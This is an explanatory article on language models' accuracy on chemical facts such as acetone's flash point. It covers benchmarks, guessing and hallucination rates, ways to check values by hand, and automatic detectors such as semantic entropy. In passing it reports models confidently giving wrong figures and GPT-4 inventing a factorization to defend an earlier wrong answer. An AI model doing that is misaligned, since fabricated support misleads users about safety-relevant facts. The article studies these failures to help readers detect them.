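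Snowballing fits Bard's argument well, since every claim in it supported the opening "Yes" even though Bard's own figures contradicted that answer. But it can hardly explain the false figures in the table. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer about a prime, it invented a factorization that supported the answer. Bard's invented figures counted against its answer, while the correct autoignition temperatures and lower explosive limits would have given it a little support.

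The rarity of the compound doesn't explain the errors either. Acetone is much more familiar than DMF, yet Bard got three figures wrong for each. Disagreement among published values explains the errors a little better. Bard gave the right density for both solvents and the right flash point for DMF, and most sources agree on these values. It was wrong about acetone's flash point, which varies between sources, and about both vapour pressures, which depend on temperature. But it was right about acetone's lower explosive limit, on which sources also differ, and wrong about DMF's, on which they agree. With only twelve figures, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

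Bard may have left nothing blank because the name was familiar and the table had cells to fill. Every row required two numbers, much as the prompt about the elements required a melting point. Split tokens seem a less likely explanation, since wrong values such as 21 mmHg instead of 180 aren't single-digit errors.

It is also possible that Bard's model had the right values stored and would have produced them if asked for one property at a time. A few new chats could have tested that. The snowballing explanation could have been tested by reversing the question and asking whether acetone is more of a fire hazard than DMF. A model that tends to start with "Yes" would then reach the right verdict, and its argument would probably agree with its table, including the wrong figures. Bard is gone, so neither test is possible now.

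## How is accuracy on chemical facts measured, and how do current models score?

Researchers have tested models newer than Bard on thousands of chemistry questions. Scores range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, sometimes on the same kind of question, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests work differently.

### What a score depends on

Asking a model for acetone's boiling point tests recall. If the question asks for an estimate from the molecule's structure, it tests calculation instead, and the correct answer may be a different number. For some questions, such as acetone's molar mass, a model can either recall the answer or calculate it from the formula, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did.

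The answer format also affects scores. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and more often if it can rule out absurd options. Runcie and colleagues avoided this in ChemIQ, their test of 816 questions about molecules, by asking only for short answers. ChemIQ also accepts any systematic name that a program can convert back into the right structure, whereas earlier tests compared the model's answer with the one name in PubChem.

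A test run without web search measures a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. If the model can search, the test measures whether the whole system finds a good page and copies the right number from it. Testing with search is closer to how many people use chatbots, but a high score is weak evidence that the model would answer correctly without it.

Testers also choose how many tries to give a model. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly on each of *k* independent tries. The chance that at least one try is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all of them are right is *p*ᵏ, or pass^k. With *p* = 0.9 and five tries, pass@k is 99.999% and pass^k is 59%. Pass@k suits problems where someone can check each attempt, such as a proof. If a company has a model fill in thousands of safety sheets that nobody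 reads, pass^k is the more suitable measure.

The last choice is how to score questions the model declines to answer. Scoring only the share of correct answers rewards guessing, so some tests deduct points for wrong answers or report them separately from refusals.

### Equal accuracy, different guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, covers factual knowledge in many fields. Besides accuracy, it measures a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Models with the same accuracy can differ on this rate. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively.

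Out of 100 questions, each model therefore did not answer 61 correctly. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of those, or about 39, and GPT-5 to 81%, or about 49. The table also includes Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%.

| Model (November 2025) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
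| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 42% |

GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions than Grok 4, but a ranking by accuracy would not show this. Deducting a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, separates the two models. It also puts Claude 4.5 Haiku ahead of GPT-5, even though Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right.

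The last column matters most to someone who already has an answer, and Haiku scores slightly worse than GPT-5 on it. A model with a low hallucination rate often abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, but the answers it does give can still be unreliable if it knows little.

Newer models differ even more. Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). On ten questions that each model failed to get right, Astra would give about six wrong answers and Argon probably none or one. The questions are hard and cover many fields, so the accuracy scores are weak evidence of whether a model knows acetone's boiling point. The guessing rates are more relevant because they suggest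 what a model does when it has no reliable value to give.

### Chemistry exams and stated confidence

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemBench, the best-known test of what language models know about chemistry. It has 2,788 questions, of which 2,544 are multiple choice. The researchers also gave 236 of the questions to 19 chemists. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist, although the chemists could search the web for some of the questions. Most of the chemists who described their background were doctoral students.

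*Nature Chemistry* published the results in May 2025, but the models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The pattern of weaknesses is still informative. Models did worse on questions that depend on looking up a specific fact, and PaperQA2, a system that searches research papers, didn't solve the problem. Mirza and colleagues think this is because such facts are in databases rather than papers. The chemists looked them up in PubChem and in GESTIS, IFA's database of hazardous substances. If that explanation is right, a chatbot that searches the wrong kind of source for a flash point may do no better than one that doesn't search.

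Exam questions also made the models look better than they were. On questions from a German certification exam on dangerous chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. But chemical safety as a whole was one of the models' weaker subjects. A model's exam score may mostly depend on whether its training data included similar questions, even when the exam is a fairly good test of a person's knowledge.

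Mirza and colleagues asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were of answering correctly. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4's ratings averaged 4.0 for the six questions it got wrong and 1.0 for the one it got right. Seven questions are too few to show that it was generally more confident when wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were more useful overall, but on hazard symbols they averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, too small a gap to help a reader tell them apart. In the University of Jena's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Kevin Jablonka, who led the project, says the chemists hesitated more than the models and questioned their own conclusions.

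Models from early 2025 were also poor at finding errors in a finished text. For *MOLERR2FIX*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of molecules written by language models, in which chemists had marked 1,193 errors, such as a misidentified functional group. The models being tested had to name the kinds of error in each description. Grok-3 did best, finding 77% of them, but 41% of the errors it reported weren't there.

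### Recalling a published value

*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, March 2026) investigated whether models work out molecular properties or repeat values memorised from well-known datasets. To check that their method could detect memorised values, the researchers also asked nine models for 45 boiling points from Wikipedia and 41 atomic weights. This check is the closest match to a plain question about acetone's boiling point. The researchers asked for each value five times, with no examples in the prompt, and told the models to reply with a number only. An answer counted as a match if its first three significant digits were right.

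| Model | Boiling points matched | Atomic weights matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.8% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 6.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.6% | 97.6% |
| All nine | 42.2% | 95.9% |

Busch and colleagues describe the boiling-point scores as mostly above 50%, but only two of the nine models passed that mark.

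The matches seem to come from memory. A model that only estimates a boiling point may get the first digit right, but its second digit will then match by chance about one time in ten. For boiling points, the second digit was right 82% of the time when the first was right, and the third was right 84% of the time when the first two were right. On a standard dataset of solubilities, the corresponding figures were 11% and 12%, close to chance. Busch and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the values are published. Boiling points appear as plain text on many independent web pages, while the solubilities circulate as data files. They couldn't check this because the developers don't disclose their training data.

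Matching three digits is a strict standard for boiling points. Acetone boils at 56.07 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.29 °C, so an answer of 56.3 °C is within the uncertainty but doesn't match 56.1. Even "56 °C", which is good enough for almost any purpose, could fail. The 42% figure therefore understates how often the models gave a usable answer.

Some of the misses were still large. The correlation between GPT-5's average answers and the true boiling points was 0.81, and it would have been very close to 1 if rounding were the only source of error. The correlation doesn't show how many answers were far off, because a few very wrong ones can lower it a lot. GPT-4.1, for example, matched 93.2% of the atomic weights, but its correlation on them was only 0.70. A count of answers within one, five and twenty degrees of the true value would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to trust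 a boiling point.

In a later run, Busch and colleagues put 30 other compounds and their boiling points in the prompt before asking, and the share of matches rose from 42% to 61%. The examples show the model which unit and how many digits to use, which may explain part of the gain. They also let a model estimate from similar compounds, so not every additional match is recalled. Still, the models could evidently give some matching answers that the plain question didn't elicit, much as in the experiments where a small change in the prompt made models get facts wrong that they otherwise knew.

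### Working out a value

*Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (Liu, 2026) tested 14 models from seven developers in early 2026, with search off. The simplest task was to give the molecular weights of five ingredients to one decimal place. Six models got all five right and the other eight missed one each, so 62 of the 70 answers were correct. Two of the five ingredients were octane and isopropyl alcohol, which are about as familiar as acetone.

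Another task asked models to estimate boiling points by the Joback method, which starts at 198 kelvin and adds a fixed amount for each group of atoms in the molecule. Half of the models got none of the five ingredients right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did best, with three each.

These scores don't measure knowledge of boiling points. Acetone has two CH₃ groups, which contribute 23.58 each, and one carbon double-bonded to oxygen, which contributes 76.75. The Joback estimate is therefore

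198 + 2 × 23.58 + 76.75 = 321.91 K,

or about 49 °C. The measured value is 56 °C. On a question like Liu's about acetone, a model that ignored the method and recalled the true boiling point would get no credit, while one that answered 49 °C would get full marks. Liu reports that several models made up the contributions of groups, so at least some of the failures were real. But the score doesn't separate a made-up calculation from a correct boiling point given in answer to the wrong question.

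The models were also told to give the calculation "in one sentence", which left little room for working. Reasoning models can do the arithmetic before the visible answer, and the two best models are both of this type. DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model, but it scored lower.

Each task has only five items, so the scores are very imprecise. Three right out of five is compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 95%, and even five out of five is compatible with a rate just below 50%. Liu worked alone, and the published answer key has a mistake. It lists 90 single bonds for squalane (C₃₀H₆₂). The correct number is 91, because a molecule without rings or multiple bonds has one fewer bond than it has atoms, and squalane has 92 atoms. Liu reports that five models answered every question in this task correctly. Either all five gave the same wrong number as the key, or the grading used a different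 number from the printed one.

Liu's study also shows how much search can matter. Most models did badly when asked to list the preservatives in five commercial products, information that few web pages give. In an additional trial with web access, Google's Gemini got all of them right.

The good results on molecular weight did not hold in a larger test. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, August 2026) has 4,484 questions and results for 23 models. One task asked for the molecular weights of 100 molecules, given as SMILES strings or systematic names. GPT-5.6-Luna was off by an average of 35 g/mol, more than half of acetone's molecular weight. Claude Sonnet 5 was off by an average of 348 g/mol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by 328 g/mol.

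Recall probably explains part of the contrast. A model may have seen octane's molecular weight hundreds of times, but it has to calculate the weight of an unfamiliar molecule. This difference can hardly explain an error of 348 g/mol, which was nearly as large as the weights themselves. Inae and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that show their reasoning. If a model starts listing atoms and runs out of space, the grader may score a number from the middle of the calculation as the answer.

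Results on a simpler task, counting a molecule's carbon atoms, support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 counted correctly only 13% of the time in ChemDIRT, while o3-mini, a much older model, scored between 70% and 92% in ChemIQ, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The two tests use different molecules, but the newer model's low score looks more like an effect of the token limit than a loss of ability. Across all of ChemIQ, Runcie and colleagues found that reasoning models from 2025 answered 50–57% of questions correctly at their highest settings, while models without reasoning answered 3–7%.

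### The same question, asked again

ChemDIRT was designed mainly to test whether the wording of a question changes the answer. For most tasks, Inae and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten versions of the question. They checked by hand that the versions meant the same thing, and used four of them. Accuracy varied most on ClinTox, a task in which models judge whether a drug failed clinical trials because it was toxic. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy ranged from 23.6% to 89.9% depending on the wording, and Llama 3's ranged from 9.5% to 90.5%.

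These swings probably don't reflect changes in what the models know. Several weaker models scored exactly 90.5% with every wording, and others scored exactly 9.5%, as would happen if 134 of the 148 drugs had the same correct answer and each model gave one answer to everything. Llama 3 seems to have switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Even with its best wording, GPT-5.6-Luna got 133 right, one fewer than a program that always gave the more common answer would get.

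A test with such lopsided answers is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows, because a slight change in the wording of a yes-or-no question can move the model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the subject. Asking for the flash points of acetone and DMF avoids this problem.

The wording effects in ChemDIRT come from difficult tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) looked for inconsistency on easy ones, testing 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of the same question.

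The size of that fall depends on how the errors are spread across questions. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would score 97% however many times each was asked. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt would get only 74% of questions right ten times in a row (0.97¹⁰). The actual result means that some errors occur on one attempt but not another, so one correct answer to an easy question doesn't guarantee a correct answer the next time.

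The exam uses questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a question about a flash point has no picture. The results are a reason to ask a question more than once, but the 14% figure is not the best models' error rate on easy questions about acetone, or on chemistry in general.

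### What the scores imply for acetone

A current model asked for acetone's molar mass will very probably give 58.08 g/mol. In early 2026, even the small models in Liu's study got most molecular weights right, and acetone is a simple, very common molecule. A current model is probably almost as likely to get acetone's boiling point right, because models from 2025 could reproduce many boiling points to three digits and the best-known compounds should be easier than average. Both estimates are inferred from these broader results rather than measured on acetone.

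None of these tests reports how often a model recalls flash points, explosive limits or vapour pressures from memory. The nearest evidence is ChemBench's low safety scores for models from 2024. None of the chemistry tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The guessing rates suggest that, without a reliable value for acetone's upper explosive limit, Gemini 4 Argon would probably abstain, while Astra would be more likely than not to give a wrong number. This is an extrapolation from questions on other subjects.

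These tests don't measure several parts of Bard's failure. They don't check whether a conclusion about two solvents follows from the figures given for them, and they don't count missing warnings, such as the warning that DMSO can pass through the skin. Except for ChemIQ's treatment of names, they also rarely accept answers that are correct under a different convention, such as an open-cup flash point.

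To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate on simple facts about solvents is below 1%, a tester needs only 299 independent questions, all answered correctly, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Six properties of 50 common solvents would provide 300 questions, each with its own conditions and tolerance. Asking about acetone 300 times would not work, because the answers would not be independent.

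## How can a reader check an answer by hand?

A reader can catch many wrong values in a chatbot's answer with a calculator and a few free databases. The quickest checks need only the answer itself, so it makes sense to do those first and then look up whatever remains uncertain. The constructed answer below contains several kinds of mistake. Its wrong flash point and vapour pressure for acetone come from the Bard answer that Stuart posted.

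> Acetone (C₃H₆O, CAS number 107-87-9) has a molar mass of 58.08 g/mol and boils at 56 °C (133 °F). Its density is 0.7845 g/mL at 20 °C. It has a flash point of −40 °C, a lower explosive limit of 2.5% and a vapour pressure of 21 mmHg at 20 °C. It evaporates slowly, so it needs no ventilation.

### Split the answer and compare its parts

This short answer contains eleven claims, which are easier to check when written one per line. "Boils at 56 °C (133 °F)" is two claims, because a wrong boiling point can come with a correct conversion. The last sentence also contains two, that acetone evaporates slowly and that it needs no ventilation. The list should include any conditions attached to a claim, such as the test method for a flash point. This answer doesn't include the method, so a reader will have to allow for both closed-cup and open-cup values.

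Some of the claims contradict each other. If acetone's flash point were −40 °C, it would give off enough vapour to ignite even in extreme cold, and far more in a warm room, which contradicts the advice about ventilation. If an answer compares two solvents, a reader can also check every "higher" and "lower" against the figures, which is enough to catch Bard's reversals.

A reader can check a vapour pressure by comparing it with that of a familiar liquid. The handbook chapter *Vapor Pressures of Pure Substances* lists water's vapour pressure as 17.5 mmHg at 20 °C. If acetone's were 21 mmHg, it would be barely more volatile than water, but it evaporates far faster.

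### Redo the conversions

The answer's conversion is correct, since 56 × 1.8 + 32 = 132.8. Converting a difference between two temperatures leaves out the 32, which is easy to forget. DMF's flash point is 136 °F above acetone's, which is a difference of 136 / 1.8, or 76 °C. Subtracting 32 first would wrongly give 58 °C.

A small mismatch may only be due to rounding. NIOSH lists an exposure limit of 1,000 ppm as 2,400 mg per cubic metre, although its conversion factor of 2.38 gives 2,380.

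Conversions can also expose errors in published data. AdvanSix gives acetone's density as 6.63 pounds per US gallon at 20 °C. One gram per millilitre is 8.345 pounds per gallon, so AdvanSix's figure is equivalent to 0.794 g/mL. LSU gives 0.790 g/mL at the same temperature. Extrapolating from LSU's densities at 20 °C and 25 °C gives 0.794 g/mL at about 16 °C. AdvanSix's figure may therefore be for 60 °F (15.6 °C), a common reference temperature in the US oil trade.

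PubChem lists odour thresholds for acetone from 3.6 to 653 mmHg, but it also lists acetone's vapour pressure at 25 °C as 231 mmHg, so acetone vapour in air at that temperature can't reach 653 mmHg. The unit should almost certainly be parts per million, as in the average threshold of 62 ppm listed just below.

### Recompute the CAS number and the molar mass

A CAS number has two to seven digits, then two more, then a single check digit, with hyphens between the groups. CAS publishes the rule for testing one. Leave out the check digit and multiply the other digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right. The last digit of the total should equal the check digit. For acetone's 67-64-1, the total is

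4 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 7 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 61,

which ends in 1, as it should.

WebElements' *CAS Registry number* presents this rule as a way to check whether a number is authentic, but a pass doesn't prove that it is, because a random number passes one time in ten. The rule is better at catching typing errors. Of the 45 ways to get exactly one digit of 67-64-1 wrong, only two pass (17-64-1 and 67-14-1). Swapping any two neighbouring digits also makes the number fail.

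Another compound's real number always passes. For the 107-87-9 in the constructed answer, the total is

7 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 7 × 3 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 49,

and the check digit is indeed 9. The number belongs to 2-pentanone, a different ketone. A number that fails is certainly wrong, but one that passes still needs a lookup.

The molar mass follows from the formula and the atomic weights of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen:

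3 × 12.011 + 6 × 1.008 + 15.999 = 58.08 g/mol.

NIST lists acetone's molar mass as 58.0791, a value based on slightly older atomic weights. PubChem also lists an "exact mass" of 58.0419, which counts only the most common isotope of each element. If a model gives the molar mass as 58.04, that figure is probably the exact mass. A correct molar mass doesn't show that the answer describes the right compound, since propanal has the same formula as acetone.

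Dividing acetone's molar mass by 29, the average for air, gives 2.0, so acetone vapour is about twice as dense as air at the same temperature. An answer that describes it as lighter than air is wrong.

### Estimate the vapour pressure from the boiling point

A liquid boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the surrounding air. For acetone at one atmosphere, that means 760 mmHg at about 56 °C. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation estimates how far the vapour pressure falls as the liquid cools:

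ln(*p*₂/*p*₁) = −(Δ*H*/*R*)(1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vapour pressures at temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, in kelvin. Δ*H* is the heat of vaporisation, the energy it takes to turn one mole of the liquid into vapour, and *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol·K). PubChem, quoting the *CRC Handbook*, has a boiling point of 56.08 °C (329.23 K) and a heat of vaporisation of 30.99 kJ/mol at 25 °C. At 20 °C (293.15 K), this gives

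ln(*p*₂/760) = −(30,990/8.314)(1/293.15 − 1/329.23) = −1.393,

so *p*₂ is 760 × 0.248, or about 189 mmHg.

The relation treats the vapour as an ideal gas, ignores the volume of the liquid and assumes that the heat of vaporisation stays constant. In fact it falls to 29.10 kJ/mol at the boiling point, and using that value gives 205 mmHg. Published vapour pressures at 20 °C lie between 180 and 184.5 mmHg, so the two estimates are between 2% and 14% too high. *Vapor Pressures*, an appendix of constants for the Antoine equation, provides a closer value. With *p* in mmHg and *T* in kelvin, the equation for acetone is

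ln *p* = 16.6513 − 2940.46/(*T* − 35.93),

which gives 185 mmHg at 20 °C.

None of these results is close to 21 mmHg. For the vapour pressure to be that low, acetone's heat of vaporisation would have to be about 80 kJ/mol, more than two and a half times its real value. PubChem also lists a second kind of measurement, the most acetone vapour that air can hold at 20 °C, which is 553 grams per cubic metre. By the ideal gas law, that corresponds to about 174 mmHg, which also rules out 21 mmHg.

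A reader can use the same estimate to find an error on a supplier's page. Fisher Scientific's *Acetone* gives a vapour pressure of 110 mmHg at 20 °C, but acetone reaches that pressure at about 9 °C.

A reader who has only a boiling point can still make a rough estimate of vapour pressure with Trouton's rule. For many liquids, the heat of vaporisation in joules per mole is about 88 times the boiling point in kelvin. The rule gives 29.0 kJ/mol for acetone, and hence a vapour pressure of 207 mmHg at 20 °C. It works less well for DMF, which boils at 153 °C, because 20 °C is 133 degrees below the boiling point. The result is 6.3 mmHg, more than twice the reference value of 2.7. That error is too large for the method to show whether Bard's 10 mmHg for DMF was wrong.

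### Compare the flash point with the explosive limit

At the flash point, the share of vapour in the air just above the liquid should be close to the lower explosive limit. That share is the vapour pressure divided by the air pressure. *Vapor Pressures of Pure Substances* lists the temperatures at which acetone reaches certain vapour pressures, from D. R. Stull's 1947 compilation. The last column gives the vapour share at an air pressure of 760 mmHg.

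| Temperature | Acetone's vapour pressure | Share of the air |
|---|---|---|
| −40.5 °C | 5 mmHg | 0.7% |
| −31.1 °C | 10 mmHg | 1.3% |
| −20.8 °C | 20 mmHg | 2.6% |
| −9.4 °C | 40 mmHg | 5.3% |
| 7.7 °C | 100 mmHg | 13.2% |

At −40 °C, acetone vapour makes up about 0.7% of the air, roughly a quarter of the 2.5% it needs to ignite. The flash point therefore cannot be −40 °C if the 2.5% limit is even roughly right. From Bard's figures alone, a reader could tell only that at least one was wrong, but the measured vapour pressures show that it was the flash point. A reader without the table can extend the Clausius–Clapeyron estimate down to −40 °C, which gives about 7 mmHg, or 0.9%, still far too little to ignite.

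Interpolated between the rows, the share reaches 2.5% between −22 °C and −21 °C. The other published limits, from 2.15% to 2.6%, give temperatures between −24 °C and −21 °C. These results are a few degrees below the usual closed-cup flash points of −20 °C to −17 °C.

Li and Li, in an article on calculating flash points, define the flash point as the temperature at which the vapour reaches the lower explosive limit. Measured flash points are usually higher than this temperature. Janès and Chaineaux (2013), in *Experimental Determination of Flash Points of Flammable Liquid Aqueous Solutions*, explain that the vapour in the test cup hasn't fully built up when the flame reaches it, so the liquid has to be slightly warmer before the vapour ignites. For a pure liquid, they put the difference at a few degrees.

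In one test, acetone flashed at −23.5 °C, slightly colder than the temperature calculated from a lower flammable limit of 2.5%. The true limit may be nearer 2.2%, the value on the international safety card, or the test may have given too low a temperature. Either way, the check is accurate enough to reject −40 °C but not to choose between −17 °C and −20 °C.

A reader can also use the Antoine equation to find a missing minus sign. Fisher Scientific lists acetone's flash point as 17 °C. By the equation, the vapour above acetone at that temperature makes up about 21% of the air, which is far above the lower flammable limit and also above the upper one. The intended value was presumably −17 °C.

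The calculation doesn't suit mixtures such as paint thinner. Janès and Chaineaux warn that when the ingredients differ in volatility, an explosive mixture of vapor and air can form 10 to 30 degrees below the measured flash point.

### Look up what is left

The constructed answer's flash point, vapour pressure and ventilation advice have already failed their checks. The reader still has to look up the CAS number, boiling point, density and lower explosive limit, and no single database is best for all four.

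| Claim | Where to look | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number, name or structure | CAS Common Chemistry | search for the number, not the name |
| Boiling point, melting point or density | PubChem | several values, sometimes with wrong labels |
| Heat of vaporisation and other thermal data | NIST WebBook | no flash points or explosive limits for acetone |
| Flash point, explosive limits or workplace exposure limits | NIOSH | temperatures in Fahrenheit |
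| Reactions with other chemicals | CAMEO Chemicals | predictions cover two chemicals at a time |
| Hazards of a particular product | the supplier's safety data sheet | applies to that grade or mixture |

CAS Common Chemistry is a free database of nearly 500,000 substances. Jacobs and colleagues describe its CAS numbers as validated, which is credible because CAS assigns them. Searching for the number a model gave makes a mistake easier to spot than searching for "acetone" and comparing the digits by eye. If a model gives 107-87-9 for acetone, for example, the search should bring up 2-pentanone. The records also list deleted and replaced numbers, so a reader can tell an outdated number from an invented one.

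PubChem is useful because it shows many values side by side, most with a source. In *Finding Chemical Safety Information*, a guide to these databases, Baysinger, Lafferty and Stuart (2023) advise confirming information in more than one source. But two web pages may share one source. PubChem and CAMEO Chemicals both give acetone's flash point as 0 °F and both credit the same 1992 compilation, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the value.

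A supplier's safety data sheet is the best source for checking an answer about a product that isn't pure acetone, since the databases describe the pure compound. Suppliers' general web pages are less reliable. Fisher Scientific's page, for example, has two wrong values in a table of fourteen properties.

For acetone, these lookups confirm the boiling point and the lower explosive limit. The density is harder to check because the constructed answer contains PubChem's value, which is labelled with the wrong temperature and applies at 25 °C. A reader who checked only PubChem would accept it.

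### Check that a cited source supports the claim

If a citation has a DOI, a reader can paste it after the address of the DOI system's website, as Baysinger and colleagues explain, and the publisher's page should open. The reader also needs to check that the title, authors and year on that page match the citation, because a real DOI can belong to a different paper. If nothing opens, the reader can search for the exact title in quotation marks before deciding that the source is invented, because chatbots often attach wrong details to real papers.

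The reader next finds the claim in the source and checks which compound and conditions it applies to. For example, a model might cite ATSDR's *Chemical and Physical Information* for an acetone density of 0.7845 g/mL at 20 °C. The document contains that number in a row labeled "Density at 20°C", but the full entry is "0.7845 g/cm3 at 25°C". The reader has to read the entry itself to see that the source contradicts the claim. ATSDR and PubChem both cite the *CRC Handbook* for this value, so the reader could check the temperature there.

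If the source repeats the number from elsewhere, the original is the better citation. A reader who can't find the source has to check the claim another way or leave it out.

### What these checks miss

None of these checks reveals an omission. CAMEO Chemicals warns that acetone reacts violently with nitric acid, which some laboratories use to clean glassware. An answer that recommends rinsing glassware with acetone could give the right boiling point, flash point and CAS number but leave out this warning.

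A reader can check for omissions by listing topics such as fire, ventilation, skin contact, incompatible chemicals and disposal before reading the answer, then looking for each one. For incompatible chemicals, the CAMEO Chemicals tool predicts which pairs of substances in a room will react, but only among those the reader remembers to enter.

A value that is correct for different conditions is also hard to catch. Acetone's vapour pressure is 231 mmHg at 25 °C. If a model gave that figure for 20 °C, it would be only about 12% above the higher Clausius–Clapeyron estimate, too close for a reader to reject it by that method.

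Purity is another condition that is easy to overlook. Janès and Chaineaux measured the flash points of acetone mixed with water and found that adding more water raised the flash point.

| Acetone in water, by volume | Closed-cup flash point |
|---|---|
| 100% | −23.5 °C |
| 50% | −12.5 °C |
| 20% | 3.0 °C |
| 10% | 16.0 °C |
| 5% | 29.5 °C |

The flash point of pure acetone is too low for a half-and-half mixture. Understating the fire risk is more dangerous, as a model's answer would if it stated that one part acetone in ten is too dilute to catch fire. That mixture can ignite at 16 °C, which is cooler than most rooms, but a reader couldn't disprove the answer with a figure for pure acetone.

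## How well do automatic checks find wrong chemical facts?

Checking one answer by hand takes a few minutes, which is too slow for a company that uses a model to fill in thousands of safety sheets, but software can check that many. Some automatic checks look for signs of model uncertainty, while others compare the answer with an outside source.

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A check that flags every answer has perfect recall but is useless. Many studies instead report a single score, the AUROC, which is the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect check scores 1.

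### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

The simplest check uses software to send the model the same question in several new chats, say, eight. The software extracts the value from each reply and flags the answer if too few replies share the most common value.

Counting exact matches among a model's answers makes the model look less certain than it is, because "−20 °C" and "−4 °F" count as different answers even though they are the same temperature. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by grouping answers by meaning.

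1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software adds up the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* and computes the entropy, SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for *P*(*c*).

Suppose a model is asked for acetone's closed-cup flash point ten times and answers −20 °C three times, −4 °F three times, −18 °C twice, 0 °F once and −40 °C once. The check's result depends on how the second model groups these answers.

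| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| By temperature | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| By temperature, with −18 and −20 °C together | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Ten replies of −40 °C | 10 | 0 |

The third row is the fairest because both values are acceptable, but a general-purpose model may not have learned that authorities differ by two degrees. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some replies gave the full date and others only the year, so the entropy was misleadingly high.

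The last row shows the more serious weakness. A model that always gives the same wrong flash point has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and state that it doesn't catch consistent ones. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method's AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more replies to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. The AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying ones. The low scores nearly follow from the definition, because an error that a model repeats 15 times has almost no entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about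 as many repeated ones. If that trend continues, agreement checks will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Asking a different model may help catch wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B did the same only 9.6% of the time.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that is given a question and an answer and instructed to decide whether the answer is right. It can assess claims that no database covers, including whether a warning is missing. But it may lack the same facts as the model it is judging.

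A language model used as a judge can also favour good writing over correct chemistry. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 alone with ChemCrow, a version of GPT-4 that could use chemistry software. Four chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers because they were more accurate, but a judge model rated GPT-4's answers higher, which were more fluent and looked more complete. The judge model was instructed to assess only whether an answer addressed the task and whether its reasoning was correct, which may partly explain the result.

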